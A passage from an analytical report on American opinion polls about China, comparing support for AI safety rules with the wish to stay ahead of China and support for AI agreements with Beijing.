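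American Compass also asked those who would restrict chip sales which argument they found most convincing. Among supporters of a full ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime such as the Chinese Communist Party. Another 17% chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead, and 18% chose the risk of stolen technology. This suggests that fear of what Beijing might do with AI matters more to them than winning a race. However, the most popular argument combines fear of AI with fear of the Party, and the survey didn't ask about them separately.

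Half of voters said that winning the AI race was very or somewhat important, though American Compass gives 54% in its summary. A quarter said that AI is "not a race" because everyone benefits from technological progress.

In YouGov's own May poll, Americans' support for sharing research with Chinese companies depended on the type of research. Only 10% thought US companies should share AI research, and 53% thought they should not. For medical research, 39% were in favor and 31% against.

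Voters might still support an AI agreement. A mutual limit on training large models would not require selling chips to China, so someone could support both the limit and the ban on chip sales. Shared safety standards might be harder to defend. If American and Chinese officials exchanged methods for testing models, opponents could describe that as giving away AI research, which most people with an opinion oppose. However, YouGov asked about companies sharing research, and people may view safety exchanges between governments differently.

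### War, arms control and parity

The Chicago Council has also asked which goals are very important in relations with China. In 2025 the most common answer was avoiding a military conflict (62%), followed by maintaining America's edge in high technology (58%). Republicans reversed the order, with 68% for the technological edge and 58% for avoiding conflict. An AI agreement might help avoid conflict but, depending on its terms, endanger the technological edge.

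Fewer respondents, 43%, called working with China on issues of common concern very important. The figure was 66% among Democrats and 23% among Republicans. The Council's 2024 report gave climate change and arms control as examples of such issues. A Republican who cares little about climate change but wants fewer Chinese missiles might well rate the two together as unimportant, so the 23% is not a reliable measure of Republican support for arms control. It also leaves out anyone who considers the goal only somewhat important.

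The Council repeated some of these questions in a joint survey with Brookings, the Washington think tank. The survey ran from September 25, the last day of Xi's state visit, to October 5, 2026. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that members of both parties called avoiding a military conflict very important. A majority of Democrats again called cooperation on shared challenges, such as arms control and climate change, very important.

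Republicans were uncomfortable with China equaling the United States as a global power and wanted the United States to stay stronger, while Democrats were divided. This matters for AI because an agreement that applies the same limits to both countries could let the weaker one catch up, or prevent the stronger one from extending its lead. Republicans might therefore object to the terms of an agreement even if they accepted the idea of one. Respondents most often attributed China's global influence to technology, with 88% citing it.

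EconoTimes' summary mentions no question about AI, so the closest item to an AI agreement is arms control. Neither the Council nor Brookings takes an official position on China policy, but according to EconoTimes, the joint report interprets the results as a sign that Americans may be open to a sustainable and predictable relationship with China.

The joint survey also asked separately about China's government and its people. Members of both parties viewed the Chinese Communist Party and the government negatively and the Chinese people favorably. Some of the support for "friendly cooperation with China" may therefore come from people thinking of ordinary Chinese people, but an AI agreement would be with the government. However, respondents credited China's political and economic system with promoting innovation, growth and good education. Democrats strongly disliked the government but still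 wanted to cooperate with it where possible.

In a survey published in January by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, respondents said they would view it negatively if China overtook the United States in power and influence, but 62% said their own lives would not get worse. Carnegie took this as a reason to doubt that Americans would make significant sacrifices to keep the lead. Older people were more worried. Responsible Statecraft reports that 52% of those over 65 expected their lives to get worse, while 73% of those under 30 did not.

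### How many people hold both views

Pew found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans had an unfavorable opinion of China (Silver and Clancy). The Chicago Council found in July that 57% wanted cooperation. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must hold both views.

Imagine 100 adults who match both results. Of these, 71 dislike China and 29 do not. Suppose that all 29 of those who don't dislike it want cooperation. That still leaves 57 − 29 = 28 supporters of cooperation, who must come from among the 71. In general, for two views held by shares *a* and *b* of the same population,

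smallest possible overlap = *a* + *b* − 100%

which here is 71% + 57% − 100% = 28%. At least 28% of adults, or about four in ten of those who dislike China, want to cooperate with it anyway. The largest possible overlap is 57%, if everyone who wants cooperation also dislikes China.

This calculation assumes that the two samples represent the same population at the same time. Pew and the Council interviewed different people almost four months apart, and Trump visited Beijing in between. If the unfavorable share had dropped to 65% by July, the minimum would be 22%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since a margin of about two points on each poll gives a margin of about three points on their sum.

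The choice of pollster affects the minimum overlap more than either. Using Gallup's 2026 unfavorable share of 61%, cited by Responsible Statecraft, lowers the minimum to 18%. The overlap is tens of millions of adults whichever figure is used.

A cross-tabulation is better evidence than this arithmetic because it counts how the same people answered both questions, which gives the actual overlap instead of a minimum. It can also show whether people who strongly dislike China answer differently from those who dislike it mildly.

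The American Compass survey allows a comparison of the two methods. In that survey, 68% of voters gave a confrontational answer to at least two of the three questions that define a hawk, and 66% wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation. Based on those totals alone, the overlap must be at least 34% of voters, and it would be about 45% if the answers were unrelated. The cross-tabulation shows that it was about 41%. The deal had the support of 55% of those who were hawkish on all three questions (39% of voters) and 69% of those who were hawkish on two (29% of voters).

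The real overlap was therefore well above the minimum, but a little below what it would be if the two answers were unrelated, because hawkish people were somewhat less likely to want a deal. If answers to the Pew and Council questions were unrelated, the overlap would be 71% of 57%, or about 40%. If the same pattern holds there, the share of Americans who dislike China and want to cooperate with it is in the thirties. This is a guess, because the questions differ and the American Compass sample covers only registered voters.

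In YouGov's May poll, 54% of adult citizens called China unfriendly or an enemy, and only 15% wanted a more distant relationship. Both figures come from the same sample, so even if all of the 15% came from the 54%, at least 39% consider China hostile but do not want a more distant relationship.

### Why people give both answers

One explanation is that people separate their feelings from their interests. They can dislike the Chinese government and still want to avoid war with it and pay less for Chinese goods. Responsible Statecraft calls this "smart pragmatism", and it fits people's willingness to accept a trade deal or shared medical research but not chip sales. Similarly, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) found that majorities in its polls with NPR and Ipsos would lower tariffs if China bought more American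 farm goods, which has an obvious benefit at home.

This combination of distrust and support for engagement also predates the current thaw. In the Council's 2014 survey, Americans preferred engagement with China, even though they gave it an average of 44 on the feeling thermometer and only 34% thought it would deal responsibly with the world's problems.

However, Americans' feelings about China and their policy preferences are partly linked. Only 40% supported cooperation in 2024, when the Council's thermometer reading was at its lowest, and the two have risen together since. The same events may have moved both, and three years of data are not enough to establish which changed first. But if a crisis made Americans as hostile as they were in 2024, the majority for cooperation could easily disappear.

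The other explanation is that people choose "friendly cooperation" because it sounds pleasant. The Council's question does not specify what the United States would give up or what would happen if China cheated, so people can choose cooperation without having thought about it. Many may not have thought about it, since in 2024 only 44% of Americans said they followed news of US-China relations at least somewhat closely, fewer than for any other issue the Council asked about. The popularity of the mixed answer that year also suggests that many people had conditions in mind that they could not express in the forced choice.

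Questions that mention a possible loss partly test the two explanations. YouGov asked in May whether it was more important to take a strong stand so that China does not take over Taiwan by force, or to maintain good relations with China. The public divided almost evenly, with 34% choosing the strong stand and 36% good relations. Support for good relations was much lower than the 57% for cooperation in general, though the comparison is rough because YouGov's respondents could decline to choose. Three years earlier, the strong stand led by 51% to 24%, so more Americans now put good relations first even when the question names something that might be lost.

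Support for confrontation also falls when survey questions mention its costs. In 2025, 34% of Americans favored significantly reducing trade with China even if it led to greater costs for consumers, down from 57% in 2021. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) reports both a growing preference for cooperation and widespread complaints that tariffs have raised the cost of living. Some of those who prefer cooperation may want cheaper goods more than they want diplomacy. They would have little reason to support or oppose an AI agreement, which would not lower prices.

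Each explanation is probably true of some people, but the surveys do not show how many. There is stronger evidence that dislike of China does not lead directly to a demand for confrontation, since a majority of the hawks in American Compass' survey wanted Trump to come home with a deal.

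## Trade-off polls: AI safety against staying ahead of China

Most Americans favor caution on AI, even when told that it would slow development. Support appears weaker when the stated drawback is falling behind other countries, but few polls have asked about that, and no two used the same wording.

### Caution with no drawback attached

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

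Support is higher still when the question is about safety rather than speed. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results that names no sponsor, reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16. Asked what they prioritized most in AI, 76% chose safety and 12% innovation. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18% and Democrats by 80% to 10%.

The party gap was therefore 7 points on safety but 22 on speed. The two polls used different methods and samples, but the contrast suggests that many Republicans want AI to be safe without thinking it is moving too fast. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the AP that she expects people to overuse AI, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me" (Ortutay and Sanders).

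Republicans also see less danger in AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious in a September 18–21 poll. Milder worry is much more common. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

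### How much Americans care about leading

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (July 2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was extremely or very important (54% to 34%).

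Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 79% of adults thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. The figure comes from a survey Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to make America more competitive in AI and other technologies. It probably includes people who consider the goal only somewhat important, in which case it agrees with Pew's survey, where the top two groups add up to 77%. About three-quarters of Americans would like the country to lead in AI, and a little over four in ten care about it a great deal.

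In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government's approach to AI to prioritize competing with China, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on human control, but Republicans were more likely to stress competition.

Older Americans care more about staying ahead, and in some polls they are also more worried about AI. Pew found that 56% of people 65 and older considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of likely voters in which 73% of those 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people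 over 60. The young may object to the pace of change while older people fear the technology more generally, or young people who vote may differ from those who do not.

### Questions that attach a price

In the Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain its rules on data security and AI safety "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing such rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% wanted to maintain the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents.

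The wording probably raised support for the rules. "Maintain" suggests that they already exist, so the other option meant removing a protection. The question also combined AI safety with data security, which appeals to people who worry about their bank details but have never thought about AI escaping control. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The stated downside was mild, since slower development need not mean losing to anyone. The survey predates the slowdown debate of September 2026.

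Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, named China in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it.

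In March 2025 the same firm asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in both parties favored them. Swartz's description of Republican opinion in 2026 is a weaker claim, since "more for than against" could mean that less than half were in favor. Naming China may have reduced Republican support, but the polls were also a year apart and differed in other wording.

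The September 2026 Politico Poll found the least support for caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary of the results. It reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

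The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, has polled Americans on the AI race more than once. TIME reported on its poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024. In each party, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could have chosen it for national security reasons.

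Two years later, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should focus more on "AI opportunity" or "AI safety review" (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). The question's introduction mentioned officials who want American companies to innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", and the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the risks to check for. Respondents favored safety review by 69% to 19%, with support from 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

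The table sorts these questions by three features that could affect the answers. The entries for Change Research and Politico are based on published descriptions of the questions.

| Poll | What respondents judged | China named? | Lost lead a stated cost? | Danger described? | Support for caution | Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing "too fast" | No | No | No | 64% | 76% and 54% |
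| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | "Safety" or "innovation" | No | No | No | 76%, against 12% | 80% and 73% |
| Gallup and SCSP | Safety rules, even if AI develops "more slowly" | No | No, only slower development | No | 80%, against 9% | 88% and 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" or being "the first country" | No | Implied | Yes | About three-quarters | 75% and 75% |
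| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety review or help to "stay ahead of foreign competitors" | No | Implied | Yes | 69%, against 19% | 74% and 62% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if US companies are less competitive | No | Partly | No | Majority | Majorities of both |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if "potentially ceding the lead" | Yes | Yes | No | Majority | Democrats more in favor; Republicans more for than against |
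| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Split | Trump voters more concerned with the lead |

### Whether support falls as the price becomes explicit

Support for caution tends to fall toward the bottom of the table. It ranges from 64% to 80% in the polls that mention no rival, and is about 70% to 75% when the alternative is being first or staying ahead. Change Research still found a majority for caution when it meant losing the lead, but Politico's respondents were split.

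In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow it down. When Politico asked that month about slowing down and potentially falling behind, it found no clear support. The three polls came out within about three weeks of one another, so a change in the national mood is unlikely to explain the difference. The prospect of falling behind is a more likely explanation, although people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it.

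Change Research and Politico both mentioned the downside of caution, but only Change Research found a majority for it. Change Research asked about stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down. People who hear that rules might "potentially" lose America the lead can hope that they won't, because companies often adapt to regulation, but it is harder to hope that a deliberate slowdown won't affect speed. So the type of caution proposed may matter as much as whether the question mentions China. The polls were also conducted at different times. By September, Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, which probably made some of his voters less willing to accept one.

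If Politico's respondents divided about evenly on the trade-off, then at least 13% of them (63% + 50% − 100%) saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity but would not accept falling behind to reduce the risk. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks a Chinese system could be just as deadly as an American one, because an American slowdown would then give up the lead without removing the danger. People who reason this way should be more open to a slowdown that binds both countries.

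The stated downside, "ceding the lead" to China, may also have seemed odd to many respondents, since three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is. People who think China is already ahead might take the phrase to mean falling further behind, but some of the support for caution in Change Research's poll could come from people who thought there was little left to lose. A question that described the consequences of falling behind, such as weaker defenses against cyberattacks, would test that support more rigorously.

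The race with China seems to matter more to Republicans than to Democrats. The parties gave identical answers in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll but were 12 points apart on its 2026 question about foreign competitors. The questions were different, however, and Republicans still chose safety review by almost three to one. Change Research found more Republicans for stricter rules than against them, even when the question named China. Trump's argument that China would gain from a slowdown has more support in his own party than elsewhere, but it does not seem to have turned most Republicans against safety rules.

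### How far wording alone moves the answers

Differences between polls mean little unless they are larger than wording alone can produce. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked the same people about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, so the results give a rough idea of how large wording effects are.

| Framing | For oversight | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
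|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal safety review process | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
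| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. The unsure share stayed between 12% and 18%, so the wording mainly shifted people between support and opposition. Democrats' answers shifted by as much as 26 points and Republicans' by 16.

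Support for oversight varied partly because respondents were offered different alternatives. Oversight did best against "no regulation", under which only the users of an AI model would be responsible for anything illegal. Just 8% chose that option, while 24% preferred company-led standards, which are easier to defend.

Two of the questions described testing AI models before release and gave the same objections, that it would slow development and give the government too much influence. 71% supported a bill requiring companies to conduct the tests, while 59% supported the testing that government experts were already doing with major companies. Support for the existing testing was lower than support for the bill by 16 points among Democrats, 13 among independents and 7 among Republicans. Democrats may have been reluctant to endorse something that the Trump administration was doing, though the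 survey had no question about their reasons.

The alternative offered mattered even more for a temporary ban on more powerful AI, which would last until research could show that such systems would be safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Quoting only the 63% would make a mutual ban with China look far more popular than this survey suggests.

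By this standard, the 11-point gap between Gallup's 80% and the AI Policy Institute's 69% is too small to attribute to foreign competition, since responses to different questions about oversight varied by 19 points within a single poll. The drop of about 30 points from Gallup's 80% to the even split in Politico's poll is harder to explain that way. But 19 points is only a rough standard, because the eight framings covered somewhat different policies and polls by different firms vary for additional reasons. Only randomized tests, which show different wordings to otherwise similar groups, can isolate the effect of mentioning China.

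The same majority preferred binding oversight in all eight framings the institute tested, and the institute concluded that this holds however the question is framed. Several framings warned of slower American innovation, but none told respondents that the country might lose its lead to China. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, so it had little reason to test the strongest argument against caution, though it did publish the wording of every question.

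In its survey, 71% of respondents also said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" mattered more in AI policy than giving developers the freedom to innovate, which 17% chose. Strategic advantage was the choice of 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. Since 69% of the same respondents wanted a focus on safety review, at least 40% wanted that focus and also put strategic advantage ahead of developers' freedom.

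The overlap is larger in Gallup's survey, where 80% want safety rules even if they slow AI development and 79% think it important for the US to have the most advanced AI. At least 59% of Americans therefore hold both views. Change Research likewise found in March 2025 that majorities wanted to keep America's lead, slow China's progress, and have stricter rules at home. Most Americans who choose caution in trade-off polls would also like the US to win the race.

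### Does thinking China is ahead make people want to race or to bargain?

Someone who thinks China is ahead might want America to hurry, because a rival with better AI could use it in war or cyberattacks. But that person might also be more willing to support an agreement, since equal limits favor whoever is behind.

Believing that America is ahead can also lead to either conclusion, because it might make a race look winnable or make this seem the best time to negotiate. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The question stated that America had an advantage without asking whether respondents agreed, so the results don't show what people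 who disagree would want.

Pew's survey comes closest to testing whether believing that China is ahead makes people eager to race, and its group figures suggest that it doesn't. If it did, one might expect the groups most likely to believe this to care more about American leadership, but they cared less. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead (43% to 30%) but less likely to consider American leadership extremely or very important (34% to 54%). Women were also more likely than men to say that China was ahead (41% to 31%) but less likely to give American leadership that much importance (36% to 50%).

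This is weak evidence, because a pattern across groups may not hold for the individuals within them. Democrats may care less about leading for reasons unrelated to which country is ahead, such as dislike of AI companies or of Trump, who often describes AI as a race. Within each party, the people who think China is ahead could still be the ones who most want the US to catch up. Pew's totals are consistent with all of the 36% who think China leads being among the 43% who care a great deal about American leadership, or with none of them being in that group.

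Pew did not report whether people who think China is ahead are more likely to want the United States to lead. Even if they are, the cause would be uncertain, since people who badly want to win may pay more attention to Chinese successes. Pollsters would also have to ask about an agreement to learn whether people who think China is ahead want to bargain.

Gallup's results suggest that many Americans lack a firm belief on which to base such a choice. Asked how U.S. progress in AI compares with other countries', 34% said the United States was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind, 12% said it was moving ahead and 32% were unsure. Pew found almost the same share unsure, 33%. Yet 80% of Gallup's respondents favored safety rules, so most people seem able to form an opinion on rules without first deciding which country is ahead.

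### Rules at home and agreements abroad

Poll support for AI regulation is not evidence of support for an agreement with Beijing. Congress can pass safety rules for American companies, and American officials can enforce them through inspections and fines, so voters who support such rules need only trust their own government to enforce them. A binding agreement with China also depends on Chinese compliance and a way to verify it.

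*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, chosen at random from a national voter file, on May 15–18. Respondents thought, by 80% to 19%, that AI regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation. But only 51% of the same voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently.

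The parties were close on the first question, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans putting the public first. On the second, six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. These figures imply that more than a third of Republicans want regulation that puts the public first and also want America to act independently. If a poll covers only regulation, readers could easily mistake these Republicans for supporters of international limits.

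The AI Policy Institute found a similar drop. In its survey, 78% supported mandatory safeguards over no regulation, but 55% supported shared safety standards with other countries, with 26% opposed. Between the two questions, support fell from 82% to 55% among Democrats and from 77% to 49% among Republicans. Part of the drop may be due to the opposing argument in the shared standards question, which said "adversaries like China" would continue without restrictions. No other question in the survey had an opposing argument that named China, so the effect of that argument cannot be separated from reluctance to work with foreign governments.

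Neither poll proposed China as the partner. The institute's question described coordination with allies, and Fox's referred only to other countries. Gallup, which asked about developing AI technology, also offered only friendly countries as partners. In its poll, 42% preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% working alone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition, by 58% to 30%, but only 19% of Republicans wanted to work alone. Americans who want to develop AI with allies such as Britain and Japan may want to do so to stay ahead of China.

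Support for worldwide limits doesn't necessarily mean support for a bargain with Beijing either. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, half of respondents said America should prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. They were choosing limits that America would enforce from a position of strength, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept.

Trade-off polls may underestimate how many people would accept an agreement with China to slow AI development. A voter who opposes slowing down because China could overtake the United States might still support a deal that slows both countries. Pollsters have begun to ask about such agreements directly.

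## Direct questions: support for AI agreements and trust in China to keep them

Most Americans favor international agreements on AI when pollsters ask about them in general terms. But nobody seems to have published a poll on whether Americans would support an AI agreement with China. In the closest poll, from May 2024, pollsters asked voters only whether the Chinese Communist Party would comply with limits on AI. About three-quarters had no trust that it would.

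There is therefore no direct evidence on whether most Americans would back or reject an AI safety agreement with Beijing.

### What pollsters have offered

No pollster appears to have asked about official talks on AI, the mildest form of agreement, although the two governments have been holding them since September. The closest question comes from a May 2026 Fox News poll, in which voters split almost evenly between coordinating with other countries on AI and acting independently. Coordination could mean anything from informal contact to shared laws. In February and March 2026, before the talks began, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5% of Americans expected AI to affect US-China relations positively. This finding doesn't show whether Americans support talks, since someone who expects AI to make relations worse may want talks all the more.

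In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 55% of likely voters supported shared safety standards with allies. Of the 15 measures on which the institute compared the parties, this was the least popular among both Democrats (55%) and Republicans (49%). The survey included about 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on their figure is around seven points after allowing for weighting. Actual support among Republicans could be above or below half, and the six-point gap between the parties could be due to chance.

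*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults, asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations were among the top three choices, along with national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. The survey was commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI.

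Many of the same people wanted their country to compete. In that survey, 59% considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found a similar combination. Its respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and Chinese dominance very unfavorably, but they preferred governance by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships. It is unclear how many imagined China as a member of those multinational bodies.

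Support is highest for treaties, at least in surveys that brief people first. *Common Ground 2026*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports that large majorities of both parties support working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. CISSM, another Maryland center, found 74% support in August 2025 for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it.

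Several polls have asked about a pause or ban, but none of those described here asked about one that China would share. Just under two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American companies should do, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people seem willing to accept a pause even though it isn't their first choice. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, also by Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

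| What the question offered | Poll | Respondents | Partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks | No published question | | | |
| Coordination on AI | Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Other countries | 51% for, 49% for acting independently; about 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans for |
| Shared safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Allies | 55% for, 26% against; 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans for |
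| A decision-making role for international scientific bodies | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Not specified | Among the top three choices |
| A treaty regulating large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation, 2026 | People in competitive states and districts | Other nations | Two-thirds support in both parties nearly everywhere |
| A treaty banning autonomous weapons | CISSM, August 2025 | US adults | Other nations | 74% for; 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans |
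| A mutual pause or ban with China | No published question | | | |

Surprisingly, support does not fall as the commitment gets stronger, from coordination to a treaty. The most likely reason is that the polls used very different methods. The Maryland researchers describe a problem and present arguments before asking for an opinion, whereas Fox News gave its respondents two short options. The rows therefore can't be used to rank the types of agreement by popularity.

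### Would naming China change the answer?

An agreement with China would probably get less support than one with unnamed countries. People who hear "other nations" may think of Britain or Japan. About a quarter of likely voters opposed shared standards even with allies. In a May YouGov poll, only 10% of Americans said US companies should share AI research with Chinese ones.

But Americans can support agreements with a country they dislike. When the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey asked about China by name, 57% preferred friendly cooperation to limiting its power. Americans also support arms control with Russia. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026) reports a May 15–18 poll of 1,112 adult citizens in which 13% supported letting the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia lapse with no replacement and 58% opposed it, including 40% who were strongly opposed.

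The Russian comparison somewhat overstates likely support for an AI agreement. The nuclear treaty already existed, so YouGov's respondents were judging a loss, and the phrase "last remaining" made the loss sound serious. An AI treaty would be new, and fewer people know what it would limit. Even on the nuclear question, 29% were unsure, and more would probably be unsure about limits on AI training.

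A majority of Americans would probably support talks with China, given the general support for cooperation and how little the United States would give up by talking. The polls aren't enough to guess whether a majority would support a binding limit on the most powerful AI systems. Opinion may have changed since these surveys, because Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. Republicans who object to agreements with China in the abstract might accept one that Trump had negotiated.

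### The 2024 poll on Chinese compliance

*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (America's New Majority Project, 2024) reports on an online survey of 2,000 registered voters on May 11–14, 2024. The project is an initiative of Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and uses polls partly to find issues and language that will mobilize voters. The project's polling partner, McLaughlin & Associates, works for Republicans.

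The published slides show four questions. On the first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit AI development, and 19% preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. For the second, respondents were told that slowing down in the United States could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose Chinese leadership in AI and 36% chose rapid American development.

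The pollsters then asked how much respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party "to comply with potential international agreements" limiting AI development. Most (74%) said they had no trust, 14% had some, 4% had a great deal, and 9% didn't know. When the pollsters then repeated the first question, 33% chose speed, up 14 points, and 50% chose limits.

| Group | No trust in the Party to comply | Chose speed at first | Chose speed at the end | Change in points |
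|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 74% | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Republicans | 82% | 19% | 35% | +16 |
| Independents | 74% | 14% | 26% | +12 |
| Democrats | 66% | 24% | 36% | +12 |
| Baby Boomers and older | 89% | 14% | 30% | +16 |
| Generation X | 83% | 16% | 36% | +20 |
| Millennials | 65% | 25% | 33% | +8 |
| Gen Z | 30% | 34% | 35% | +1 |

The generations with the least trust in the Chinese Communist Party changed their answers the most. This suggests that worry about China, and not just hearing the question twice, caused much of the shift. Democrats and Republicans differed far less than the generations did, with Democrats slightly more likely to choose speed both times.

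If the interviews followed the order of the slides, respondents answered the compliance question just before the repeated one. The 14-point change would then reflect both the thought of China leading and the thought of China cheating, and the poll cannot separate the two effects. Some respondents may also have taken the repetition as a hint to reconsider, and the poll had no comparison group that answered the policy question twice without hearing about China. The 14 points are a net change, so if anyone moved from speed to limits, more than 14% of voters changed their answer.

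Respondents heard only one side of the argument. The second question mentioned what might happen if America slowed down alone, but the poll did not mention that both countries could slow down together, or ask whether people wanted the agreement they were being asked to distrust. It is a fair test of how voters respond to an unanswered warning about China. Half still preferred limits after hearing that warning, and America's New Majority Project acknowledged in its advice on using the data that rapid development is still a minority position.

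The 74% is probably a little too high as a measure of outright distrust. The question offered no option between "somewhat" and "no trust", so people with a little trust in the Party had to overstate or understate it. The question also came soon after one that presented the Party as a threat.

The figure is also old. Americans have warmed to China since 2024, and if they have also come to trust it more, fewer than 74% would now say they have no trust in it. However, the Pew Research Center found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans had little or no confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs. Doing the right thing is not quite the same as keeping a promise, but the result is recent and high, and Pew has no stake in the answer, so it is unlikely that most Americans have come to trust Beijing.

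According to America's New Majority Project, 49% of Gen Z voters in the 2024 poll trusted the Party at least somewhat to comply. This should not be taken as evidence that young Americans trust the Chinese government. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 21% of adults under 35 had confidence in Xi, even though young people's views of China had grown warmer by then. The 2024 poll also included fewer than 300 Gen Z voters, and young respondents in online surveys sometimes click through without reading.

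### Why people might want an agreement they expect China to break

If 74% of voters have no trust in China to comply, any AI agreement with more than 26% support must have some supporters who expect or at least fear cheating. With 55% support, the level the AI Policy Institute found for shared standards with allies, these distrustful supporters would make up at least 29% of all voters (55% + 74% − 100%), or more than half of the agreement's supporters.

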